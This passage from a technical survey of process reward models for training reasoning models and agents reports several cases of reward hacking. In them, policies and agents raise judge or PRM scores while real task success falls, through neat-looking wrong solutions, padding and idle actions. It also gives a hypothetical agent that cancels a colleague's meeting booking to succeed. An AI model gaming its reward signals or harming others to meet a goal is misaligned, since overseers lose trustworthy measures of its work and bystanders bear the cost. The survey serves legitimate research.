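But DeepSeek published no comparison of otherwise identical runs with and without a PRM, so R1's success doesn't show that step rewards would have added nothing. Model size may matter too. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and gains appeared only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. The policies trained in Math-Shepherd and by Setlur and colleagues had at most 9 billion parameters. A small model finds fewer right answers to learn from, so it may benefit more from step rewards.

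R1's accuracy also says little about whether its reasoning is sound, because the accuracy reward ignores every line before the answer.

DeepSeek's researchers call scaling up this kind of training an open challenge for tasks without a reliable check. For these tasks, they relied on human-written examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred updates. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks among those with no exact check.

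A PRM also has less room to improve R1's accuracy at test time. On AIME 2024, voting raised that accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%, and at least one of 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems. The exam has 30 problems, so using a perfect verifier to choose among those attempts would have given only one more correct answer than voting did.

### VeriGate: using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

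A PRM might help GRPO learn from questions where every sampled solution is wrong. Those solutions all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that 16 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, every attempt failed on 45.6% of MATH training problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

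VeriGate uses the PRM only for these questions. If at least one answer is right and at least one is wrong, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO. If all are wrong, each step j of solution i gets the sum of the PRM scores from that step onwards:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the number of steps in the solution, and $\bar{c}$ and σ(c) are the mean and standard deviation of all these sums for the question. The PRM can therefore never override the answer check when the check gives solutions different results.

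These are the average accuracies of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy over six mathematics test sets:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Answer check only (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores only | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards on every question | 21.7% |
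| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate matters far more than how the step scores enter the reward. Training on the product of PRM scores without the gate more than halved the policy's accuracy, even though the PRM was Qwen's 7B model, one of the best of its kind at finding errors. The same reward slightly outperformed ordinary GRPO once the gate was added.

VeriGate's own advantage is small. It raised average accuracy over GRPO by 3.0 points for this policy and 1.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The average improvements of about 20% and 12% that Agrawal, Liu and Huang report are averages of relative gains. Most of the smaller model's gain came from one test set, AMC, where its accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Its lead over Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, was only 1.2 points.

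The experiments also measured the hacking that DeepSeek had only described. On a set of hard problems, the policy trained on the product of scores from Qwen's PRM averaged 0.51 from that PRM but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's PRM, which it had not trained against, and just 1.7% of its answers were right. One of its solutions was a tidy list of numbered steps that Qwen's PRM rated highly even though the final answer was wrong. The VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 from Qwen's PRM and 0.14 from Math-Shepherd's, a much smaller gap, but it was no more accurate on these problems, with only 1.6% of its answers right.

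VeriGate may also bring back the incentive to pad solutions. Agrawal, Liu and Huang prove that a policy gains nothing by raising all the sums for a question equally, but padding changes them unequally. For example, two wrong solutions might have four and ten steps, with every step scoring 0.9. The sums for the short solution run from 3.6 down to 0.9, and those for the long one from 9.0 down to 0.9. The mean of all 14 sums is about 4.2, so every step of the short solution gets a negative advantage, while the first six steps of the long one get a positive advantage. The gate limits this problem to questions on which every answer was wrong.

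Other methods, including PRIME and the effective reward of Setlur and colleagues, always add the step score to an outcome reward. Agrawal, Liu and Huang also tested such a mixture, but they prefer the gate because a mixture needs an extra weight and lets the PRM influence the reward on questions that the answer check could handle alone.

### What an accurate step reward could do

An experiment from August 2026 gives an idea of the potential gain if the step scores were reliable. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a single AIME problem, which asks for the number of pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy

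$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0.$$

The left side factors as (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

The model solved this problem 3.9% of the time before training. Training that rewarded only the right answer raised this to 10.2%. In another run, a language model served as the PRM and gave partial credit for five milestones in the solution, with more credit for later ones. That run raised the success rate to 92.2%, and some of the trained model's solutions took a different route from the reference solution.

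Clay and colleagues built the reward for one problem and tested the model on that same problem, so the result shows that an accurate step reward helps, but not whether anyone can build one for thousands of problems. The 10.2% may not be a hard limit for outcome rewards. In the same study, a model that initially produced a target sentence 3.5% of the time reached 99.9% with an all-or-nothing reward. When the researchers first trained the model to avoid the right answer, neither that reward nor partial credit raised its success rate above zero, although it did learn to reach some of the milestones.

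### What is public about PRMs in frontier training

DeepSeek's account is unusually detailed, but it covers one family of models from January 2025. Researchers at OpenAI, Google and Alibaba have published work on PRMs, but that work doesn't show whether the companies use PRMs to train their main models. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't disclose their rewards in enough detail to tell. The published experiments that favor step rewards in training used much smaller models than R1, and a company that had made step rewards work at full scale would have commercial reasons to keep the method secret.

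## Scoring an agent's actions by their results: two studies named AgentPRM

The text an agent writes can click a button, run a command or send a message, and the environment responds. Two 2025 studies, which both call their model AgentPRM, score such actions by how the agent's runs turned out. Their labels are estimates of success, like Math-Shepherd's, but an environment makes these estimates harder to obtain and changes what counts as a good step.

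### When a step is an action

Reinforcement learning describes an agent's task as a decision process. At turn t, the agent is in a state $s_t$, which for a language model is the task plus everything it has seen and done so far. It chooses an action $a_t$, which consists of some reasoning and a command. The environment returns an observation, such as a new web page, which becomes part of the next state. The reward usually comes only at the end, when a program checks whether the agent has completed the task.

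A mathematical solution fits the same scheme, but its next state is just the old text plus one more line. It is harder to say whether a step is correct when an agent acts in an environment. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, give the example of a web agent that clicks a button, lands on the wrong page and returns with the back button. The click was a mistake, but it wasted only a couple of turns. They also describe an agent trying to post a comment that must first log in, which takes it away from the comment box.

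Outcomes can also be random. A customer may answer the same question in different ways, so a good action sometimes ends in failure and a bad one in success. Some actions can't be undone, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions sending an email and deleting a file as examples. Math-Shepherd made its labels by going back to a step and trying eight times to finish from there. That is easy with a half-written solution, but an agent can't go back to the point before it sent an email.

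Beam search has the same problem, because it repeatedly returns to half-finished runs. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, considers beam search impractical for agents because nobody can list the possible next states in advance. Xi and colleagues use it, but only in simulators, and they assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Under that assumption, a program can return to any earlier point by replaying the actions that led to it.

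### Choudhury's training loop

Choudhury worked with ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent types commands like "go to shelf 1" and has 30 actions to finish. The agent and the PRM both started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the agent first learned from example runs. Training then went in rounds:

1. The agent plays each game several times, and a program records which runs succeed.
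2. For every state and action in the records, the program averages the returns of all the runs that passed through them.
3. The PRM learns to predict these averages.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the agent favor actions that the PRM scores highly.

If G(s, a) is the set of runs that took action a in state s, the label is

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau \in G(s,a)} \; \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k,$$

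where t is the turn at which run τ took the action, T the number of turns, $r_k$ the reward at turn k and γ the discount. The only reward is for success at the end, so with γ below 1 a quick success counts for more than a slow one.

Suppose the agent plays the mug game eight times. In five runs it looks on the countertop first, and four of those succeed. In the other three it looks in the fridge first, and one succeeds. Without a discount, looking on the countertop first gets the label 4/5 = 0.8, and looking in the fridge first gets 1/3 ≈ 0.33. No run has to restart from the middle, so the method also works where an agent can't return to an earlier state.

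The averaging has a limited effect, though, because the state is the whole history, so two runs share a state only while they have been identical. Once they diverge, each action's label comes from a single run and records only how that run ended. Uesato and colleagues labeled steps for their ORM the same way. Choudhury notes that relatively few states came up more than once, so the PRM has to do most of the averaging itself, by scoring similar situations alike.

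In the fourth stage, the new agent π solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{i-1}\big).$$

The first term is the PRM's average score for the agent's actions. The second is a penalty for choosing differently from the previous round's agent, $\pi_{i-1}$. The PRM was trained only on runs from $\pi_{i-1}$, so its scores become less reliable as the new agent behaves less like that agent. In practice, the agent generates two candidate actions for a recorded state, the PRM ranks them, and training makes the higher-ranked one more likely.

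The PRM can also help after training. At each turn, the agent proposes 16 actions and carries out only the one the PRM scores highest. This is best-of-N applied to single actions, and the agent never has to undo an action.

| Agent | Success alone | Success with best-of-16 at each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
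| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 76.1% of the games with a prompt alone, and GPT-4o solved 65.7%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 134 games, so the gain in the third round is only three games. The paper gives the number of training runs behind these results as 10,000 per round in one place and 70,000 in another.

The table shows that the loop works, but not that step scores are the reason. Choudhury did not train a similar agent on success or failure alone, the obvious baseline after DeepSeek-R1. Choudhury argues that outcome rewards are infeasible when runs are long and access to the environment is limited.

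The choice of practice states mattered about as much as another round of training. In round 1, Choudhury kept the same PRM but took half of the practice states from an expert's runs, and peak success rose from 73.9% to 82%. Adding a few prompt lines telling the agent to explore possible strategies raised it to 84%.

Choudhury expected ranking two actions in the same state to be easier than predicting an absolute score for each, but PRMs trained with either objective gave similar results. The ranking version had less data, since it can use only states from which the agent tried more than one action.

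### Success falls while the PRM's score rises

Choudhury also documents a clear case of reward hacking. With a PRM trained on 10,000 runs, the agent's success rate reached 82%, then began to fall after 400 training steps and ended at 70%, even though the PRM's score on validation data kept rising.

Choudhury gives two general causes of such hacking. The agent may drift too far from the runs the PRM was trained on, or the PRM may have been trained on too few runs. The penalty in the training objective limits the drift, so this experiment was meant to examine the second cause. Milder exploitation of the PRM may also explain why success leveled off within every round. Retraining the PRM on the new agent's runs allowed further progress.

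This kind of hacking is hard to detect without measuring success directly. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, but all their scores kept rising, so comparing them gave no warning. In ALFWorld, a program checks whether the agent succeeded, so the developer can stop training when the success rate peaks. Without such a program, the agent would seem to be improving because its PRM score was still rising.

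A PRM trained on few runs can also lower an agent's success early in training. In another experiment with 10,000 runs, success dropped from 64% to 32% before it recovered. Choudhury stabilized training by mixing in the advantage of each action for a second, fixed agent, much as Setlur and colleagues used a prover in mathematics. The second agent solved only 65% of the games, but its advantage estimates came from 70,000 runs, and the trained agent reached 82%.

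*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports similar hacking by a video-editing agent trained on an outcome reward plus a judge's score for each turn. After 30 updates, the judge's scores kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent may have overused behaviors that the judge scored highly, leaving too few turns to finish the task. Phasing out the turn scores between updates 20 and 30 largely solved the problem. But the resulting agent averaged 0.568 on the first three task types, barely above the 0.559 of an agent trained on outcomes alone.

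### InversePRM: learning from demonstrations

For tasks where no program can check for success, Choudhury proposes InversePRM, which learns from an expert's demonstrations. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior.

The PRM's score Q(s, a) stands for all the reward from an action onward. The reward for that action alone is therefore the difference between its score and the next one:

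$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the current agent would choose there. If the score is 0.9 now and 0.7 for the next action, the implied reward is 0.2 without a discount. Training pushes this difference up for steps from the expert's runs and down for steps from the agent's own runs. The agent then trains against the PRM as before, and its new runs join the negative examples.

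The expert, an 8-billion-parameter model that solved 91.0% of the games, supplied 10,000 demonstrations. InversePRM raised the agent's success rate from 64.9% to 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. Direct imitation of the same demonstrations gave only 63.4%. According to Choudhury, this is because an imitator can't recover once it leaves the expert's path, whereas an InversePRM agent also learns from its own mistakes.

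AgentPRM reached only 73.9% in its first round, so InversePRM's expert demonstrations saved a good deal of trial and error. The comparison slightly favors InversePRM, because 10,000 runs by a strong expert contain much more information than a success check. InversePRM also labels each step by whether the expert or the agent took it, so as the agent improves, more and more of the negative examples will be good actions.

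### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues argue that an agent's PRM should capture two things. Promise is a success estimate, and progress is its change from the previous step, which Setlur and colleagues had already used in mathematics. Their PRM still outputs one number per step, $M_t$. Progress comes in through the training loss, which for one step is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_t - \hat{Q}_t\big)^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\Big[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\Big]^2,$$

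where $\hat{Q}_t$ is the target and β is 1 in the experiments.

Suppose the targets for two neighboring steps are 0.5 and 0.6. One PRM predicts 0.6 and 0.7, and another predicts 0.6 and 0.5. Both are off by 0.1 on each step, so the promise term penalizes them equally. The progress term penalizes only the second PRM, because it predicts that the second action did harm when the action helped.

The change in score measures the merit of an action only if results are not random. Otherwise, part of the change is due to luck. For example, if a search happens to return the right product at the top, the chance of success rises before the agent does anything, and the next click gets the credit.

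The targets come from temporal-difference learning, which uses the PRM's later scores to correct its earlier ones. The change at each step is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma M_t - M_{t-1},$$

and the target adds up the present and later changes, with less weight on distant ones:

$$\hat{Q}_t = M_{t-1} + \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}.$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later changes count. The target for the last action is the actual outcome.

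In this invented example, an agent has to post a comment. There is no discount, λ is 0.5, and the successful last action counts as a fourth step with a value of 1.

| Step | Current score | Change | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the article | 0.3 | | |
| 2. Leaves for the login page | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3. Logs in and returns | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4. Posts the comment | 1 (success) | +0.4 | 1 |

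The PRM currently scores the detour lower than the step before it. Its new target is

$$0.3 - 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.5,$$

so training raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5 because of what the detour led to. Had the last action failed, the target would have been 0.25.

Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95 in their experiments. With that value, the detour's target would be 0.94 after a success and 0.04 after a failure, close to the result itself. The PRM's own scores therefore hardly affect the targets in short runs like this one, but they have more effect in the first steps of a run with 20 actions.

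This method needs only complete runs. For comparison, Xi and colleagues trained a PRM on Math-Shepherd's hard labels, with 16 continuations from every step. That took 1.9 times as many tokens on a shopping task and 2.8 times as many in a grid world, and the PRM did worse in every test. However, with 16 continuations per step, hard labeling marks many bad steps as good.

### Results in a shop, a grid world and a crafting game

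Xi and colleagues tested their PRM in three simulators. In WebShop, the agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. In BabyAI, it moves through a grid world and handles objects such as keys and boxes. In TextCraft, it makes Minecraft items from ingredients. The table gives results for beam search that keeps eight runs and tries eight actions from each. The BabyAI figures are average rewards, and the others are success rates.

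| Agent | Task | No search | ORM | Promise only | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | WebShop | 30.5 | 8.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | BabyAI | 37.6 | 78.8 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | TextCraft | 27.8 | 27.8 | 26.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | WebShop | 46.0 | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | BabyAI | 67.4 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TextCraft | 29.8 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

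With the small agent on WebShop, wider searches guided by the ORM did worse. The success rate was 19.5% when the search kept two runs and tried two actions from each, 18.5% with four and four, and 8.0% with eight and eight. Without search, the same agent succeeded 30.5% of the time. The ORM was trained to score finished runs, so its scores for half-finished ones were probably unreliable, and unreliable scores do more harm in a wider search.

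The promise-only model copies the result of each run to all of its steps. AgentPRM beats it by a wide margin with the 3B agent on WebShop and TextCraft, but the gaps on BabyAI could easily be chance, since each simulator has only 90 to 100 test tasks. Xi and colleagues also trained AgentPRM without the progress term, and it did worse. On GSM8K, AgentPRM's advantage nearly disappeared. With the 3B model, it scored 73.4%, compared with 72.9% for the ORM and 71.2% for the promise-only model.

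Xi and colleagues also used the PRM in reinforcement learning, and report more stable training than with the other reward models. But the reward was only the PRM's score for the last step. The experiment shows that AgentPRM can score a whole run well, but it does not test whether rewarding each step helps.

Oh and colleagues later followed the same recipe with a 7-billion-parameter agent on WebShop. Choosing the best of eight runs by AgentPRM's score gave 33.0% success, compared with 31.0% for picking a run at random and 45.0% for a perfect selector. The small improvement over random choice suggests that the earlier large gains on WebShop may not carry over to other set-ups.

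### What the labels share with human step labels

Like the PRM of Lightman and colleagues, both AgentPRMs score every step, and developers can use the scores in the same ways. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, treats all PRMs as a means of credit assignment. That description fits the two AgentPRMs well but PRM800K less well, because PRM800K's labels don't depend on the final result.

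As with Math-Shepherd, no one reads the steps that an AgentPRM learns to score highly. For example, an agent asked to book a meeting room might cancel a colleague's booking to free one. If the program checks only that the agent now has a room, the cancellation gets a high label because it led to success. A person labeling the steps would probably object to it.

Like any success estimate, the labels also depend on the agent's skill, so picking up the right mug gets a low label while the agent still usually fails to heat it. An ALFWorld agent that looks in a likely cabinet, finds it empty and then runs out of turns gets a label of zero for looking there, whereas OpenAI's labelers could approve a reasonable attempt that failed.

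Xi and colleagues justify the switch by saying that agents' actions are not clearly right or wrong. This is true of detours and clicks the agent can undo, but choosing the wrong shoe size is plainly a mistake, and a person can label it as one. InversePRM's reward is closer to human approval if the demonstrators are people, since it rewards the agent for acting as they would.

### Step credit without training a PRM

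Several studies from 2026 get step scores for agents without training a PRM at all. Oh and colleagues compare a model that has been through reinforcement learning with the reference model it started from. If training rewards a policy but penalizes it for moving away from its reference, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)},$$

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The value of the state, V(s), equals β log Z(s), so taking logarithms gives

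$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which is the advantage of the action. PRIME uses the same kind of ratio, but it has to train a reward model on outcomes. Here, both models already exist. The formula also holds when results are random, because Q and V are averages over whatever might happen next.

It is exact only for a perfectly trained policy and its true reference, and the advantage refers to whatever reward the developer used in training. Published models meet these conditions only roughly. Still, when Oh and colleagues used the ratio to choose among eight runs, Qwen3.5-9B's average success rate on four agent benchmarks rose from 54.7% to 62.1%. They chose the best way of combining the token scores for each benchmark, which inflates this figure, but with one fixed rule the ratio still had the best average rank of the eight methods they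 compared.

They also tested the ratio on two puzzle games with the true reference model. In Sokoban, where every move has a fixed result, using the ratio to choose among 128 runs yielded a successful one for every starting position. In FrozenLake, where the intended move works only 80% of the time, it did far worse than a perfect selector. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because two runs with equally good moves can end differently, and a score for the moves can't show which one succeeded.

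Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, use an existing model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. Their method, DM-PRM, gives it a record of the whole run, including whether the agent succeeded, and asks of each step whether it made progress. If $p$ is the answer for a step, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the runs of that task, the step's new advantage is

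$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{outcome}} + w\,\frac{p-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)},$$

where w sets the weight of the step score. The second term still carries information when every run fails, as happened on 9 of the first 16 ALFWorld tasks.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues, unlike Choudhury, compared their agents with ones trained on outcomes alone. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent, DM-PRM raised success from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. However, the GiGPO algorithm, which gives actions credit by comparing runs that pass through the same state, achieved much of the ALFWorld gain without any judge, reaching 86.3%.

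The agent's performance depends heavily on where the step scores come from. As a control, the researchers replaced the model with a rule that approved any valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without helping with the task. After 60 updates it solved 11.4% of the games, compared with 37.1% for training on outcomes alone and 72.1% for DM-PRM. These figures come from single runs, but the differences are large.

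DM-PRM's scores also caused a problem on WebShop at first. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the model gave purchases an average score of 0.08 and searches 0.46. Rewarding steps that scored above the overall average, μ, therefore taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Replacing μ with the average for the same kind of action solved this, because each purchase was then compared only with other purchases. DM-PRM needs no step labels, but someone still has to notice such problems and write a suitable question for each environment, such as the ALFWorld question, which specifies which moves count as useful.

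General language models can also serve as judges, but their biases can affect the agents trained on their scores. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score every action of three cooperating data-science agents from 0 to 10. Gemini could identify which agent caused an error, for example by marking down the agent that failed to save a file instead of the one that couldn't find it. But it scored actions higher on regression tasks (predicting a number) than on classification tasks (predicting a category). Late in training, success on classification tasks fell from 56.2% back to its starting level of 43.8%, while success on regression tasks held steady at 87.5%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned to exploit the judge's bias, but with only six test tasks, this remains a guess.

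## Web-Shepherd and AgentProcessBench: human judgments of agents' steps

The two AgentPRMs took their labels from how runs ended, but two other projects went back to human judgment. In *WEB-SHEPHERD*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM for web agents on tasks that people had demonstrated. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of 1,000 runs by tool-using agents, then tested how well language models could reproduce the labels.

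### Judging an action before the agent takes it

Best-of-N with an ORM works for mathematics, but Kim and colleagues point out that a web agent can't book a flight eight times and keep the best attempt, because the tickets may be non-refundable. They conclude that a web agent needs a PRM, which can score an action before the agent carries it out.

The argument is sound for purchases, messages and deletions, but much of a web agent's work is searching and reading, which it can repeat freely. The argument also doesn't establish what the score should measure. Choudhury's AgentPRM also ranked actions before the agent took them, but it used estimates of success instead of human judgments.

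Developers of web agents had mostly prompted a general model to act as the judge, which is expensive. Kim and colleagues estimated that a GPT-4o tree search over the 812 tasks of WebArena, a set of simulated websites, would cost about $14,000. They wanted a small model that was cheaper and more accurate.

### Demonstrations and rejected actions

After three hours of training, the annotators wrote 20 tasks for each of 50 real websites and carried them out in a browser while a program recorded every action. Project managers discarded 15% of the results, which left 851 tasks. A typical easy task took five actions and a typical hard one about 20.

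Each recorded action became the preferred action for its situation. To get rejected actions, Kim and colleagues had several language models propose a next action in the same situation and kept up to five proposals that differed from the person's choice. The dataset has 9,473 preferred and 30,960 rejected actions. The abstract's figure of "40K" preference pairs appears to be the sum of the two, so the actual number of pairs is about 31,000.

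Human demonstrators chose the preferred actions, but nobody checked whether each rejected action in the training data was wrong. For example, a demonstrator might click on a search box before typing, while a model proposes typing "Sony Camera" into the box directly, which also works. Rules filter out some cases like this, but they are crude. If the demonstrator scrolled, any other kind of action counts as rejected, even a search that would have found the same item faster. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can't guarantee correct labels. A PRM trained on such data may learn to give low scores to any route except the demonstrator's.

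### A reward based on a checklist

Web-Shepherd scores an action by first breaking the task into a checklist of subgoals, then assessing how far the agent has got with each one. GPT-4o wrote the training checklists from the instructions and the human demonstrations, usually with three to five items. The items are deliberately broad, so "Apply the filters" is one item regardless of how many filters there are or the order in which the agent sets them. New tasks have no demonstration, so Web-Shepherd writes their checklists itself.

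To score a proposed action, the model writes a short assessment and then marks each item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". With L items, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\Big],$$

where $P_l$ is the probability the model gives to each mark for item l.

Suppose that the task is to reserve a table, and the checklist is to find the restaurant, choose a time, enter contact details and confirm. The agent has found the restaurant and is about to pick a date. If the model is certain of its marks, the reward is

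$$\frac{1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0}{4} = 0.375.$$

If it instead gives the second item a 20% chance of being done and an 80% chance of being in progress, that item contributes 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and the reward is 0.40. Such small differences matter for ranking because four items with certain marks allow only nine different rewards, so several candidate actions will often tie. Using probabilities instead of the printed marks raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score for ranking every step of a task correctly from 14.8% to 48.2%. Averaging over five assessments raised it to 63.7%.

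This reward measures how much of the task the agent has done, not whether a step is correct or how likely the agent is to succeed. An agent that completes three of four subgoals and then gets hopelessly stuck still scores 0.75, although its chance of success is zero. Signing the user up for an unwanted newsletter doesn't lower the reward unless the checklist or the written assessment takes account of it. When the candidate actions all follow the same history, though, the reward favors the one that adds most to the checklist's completion, which is a form of the progress that Setlur and colleagues rewarded in mathematics.

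### WebRewardBench

Kim and colleagues also built a test, WebRewardBench, with 776 steps from 220 tasks. At each step the judge scores five actions, one from a human demonstration and four proposed by models. For this test, the researchers did check the rejected actions by hand. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which the judge ranks the human action first at every step.

All the judges below received a reference checklist and a text version of the web page. Mind2Web is a collection of human demonstrations on real websites, and its column gives the range over three test sets.

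| Judge | WebArena, single steps | WebArena, whole tasks | Mind2Web, whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 15.0% | 5.1–11.6% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 85.5% | 60.0% | 43.6–55.0% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 95.7% | 85.0% | 51.3–61.2% |

The WebArena part has only 69 steps, and the percentages imply that these come from 20 tasks, so 85.0% is 17 tasks and 15.0% is three. Trajectory accuracy also magnifies differences between judges. With an average of 3.45 steps per task and independent errors, a judge that is right on 53.6% of steps would be right on every step in about 12% of tasks, and one that is right on 95.7% of steps would do so in about 86%.

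When Web-Shepherd 8B had to write its own checklists, its trajectory accuracy fell to 80.0% on WebArena and to between 38.5% and 50.0% on Mind2Web. The same change cut GPT-4o's WebArena score to 5.0%.

The comparison favors Web-Shepherd in one respect. In both its training data and the test, the right actions came from people and the wrong ones from language models, including some of the same models. A PRM trained on such data could therefore do well partly by learning to recognize human actions, while GPT-4o had no such training.

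### Guiding an agent on WebArena-lite

A second experiment avoids this problem because every candidate action comes from the agent. It uses WebArena-lite, which has 165 tasks on simulated shopping, discussion, mapping and software-development sites. At each step, the agent proposed five actions and executed the one the judge scored highest.

| Judge | Success with GPT-4o-mini as agent | Success with GPT-4o as agent |
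|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64% | 31.52% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.75% | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 24.24% | 26.67% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.12% | 36.97% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.55% | 39.39% |

The GPT-4o-mini agent completed 57 tasks with Web-Shepherd 8B as the judge and 39 with no judge. The abstract describes this 10.9-point gain as a gain over GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the table shows that it is the gain over using no judge. The gain over GPT-4o-mini as the judge is 10.3 points if that judge has a checklist and 18.8 if it doesn't.

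A poor judge can make an agent perform worse than it would with no judge. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered the stronger agent's success by almost five points, even with a checklist. Web-Shepherd was also much cheaper to run, at an estimated $4.67 per 1,000 test instances for the 3B version, compared with $43.57 for GPT-4o-mini and $435.74 for GPT-4o.

Judging an action in advance requires predicting its effect, and Web-Shepherd sometimes gets this wrong. In one published failure, it gave a low score to scrolling down, although scrolling would have revealed the save button the agent needed. In another, its checklist included a visit to a customer-reviews section that didn't exist. Kim and colleagues left reinforcement learning for future work, so their results don't show whether an agent could learn to exploit the checklist.

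Web-Shepherd's skill also seems tied to websites. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests PRMs on 984 pairs of actions by agents that call software tools. In each pair, one action is right and the other is a plausible mistake. Three language models checked the labels, and their verdicts matched human judgment on 96% of 100 sampled pairs. Web-Shepherd 8B chose the right action 49.2% of the time, which is about chance, while GPT-5 scored 74.4%. A 4-billion-parameter PRM that Li and colleagues trained on part of the benchmark's own data scored highest, at 78.6%. Its lead came from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark that supplied some of its training data. It scored 86.4% there and GPT-5 scored 44.1%, but GPT-5 did better on the two parts of ToolPRMBench that this PRM hadn't trained on. GPT-5's below-chance score on BFCL is odd, because it was one of the three models that checked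 the labels. BFCL's "right" actions may depend on conventions that a judge has to learn from examples.

### Labeling every step of a run

AgentProcessBench contains human judgments of the steps agents took, whereas Web-Shepherd's annotators only showed what they would do themselves. It covers 200 tasks, each attempted by five models, which gives 1,000 runs and 8,509 labeled steps. The tasks come from BFCL, HotpotQA, GAIA and τ²-Bench. HotpotQA's questions require several searches, GAIA's research tasks involve web and file tools, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service with rules the agent must follow.

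Annotators gave each step one of three labels:

- **+1** for a step that is correct and moves the task forward, including one that finds and repairs an earlier mistake.
- **0** for a reasonable step with little or unclear effect, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead.
- **−1** for a step that is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output, inventing evidence, breaking a rule or repeating a failed action unchanged.

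The neutral label exists because an agent often has to try things to find out how its environment works. An agent that follows a dead link learns to look elsewhere, and punishing the attempt would discourage necessary exploration.

Under these rules, every step that depends on an earlier wrong step also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. Without this rule, an agent that looked up the wrong customer could get credit for updating that customer's address.

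PRM800K's labels were also positive, neutral or negative, but its labelers stopped at the first mistake. In this invented example, an airline's customer asks for a refund and eventually gets it:

| Step | AgentProcessBench | PRM800K's rules | Copied from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the booking | +1 | Positive | Success |
| 2. Opens the refund policy, but the page times out | 0 | Neutral | Success |
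| 3. Wrongly says that the ticket is non-refundable | −1 | Negative | Success |
| 4. Offers a voucher instead | −1 | No label | Success |
| 5. Reads the policy and corrects the mistake | +1 | No label | Success |
| 6. Issues the refund | +1 | No label | Success |

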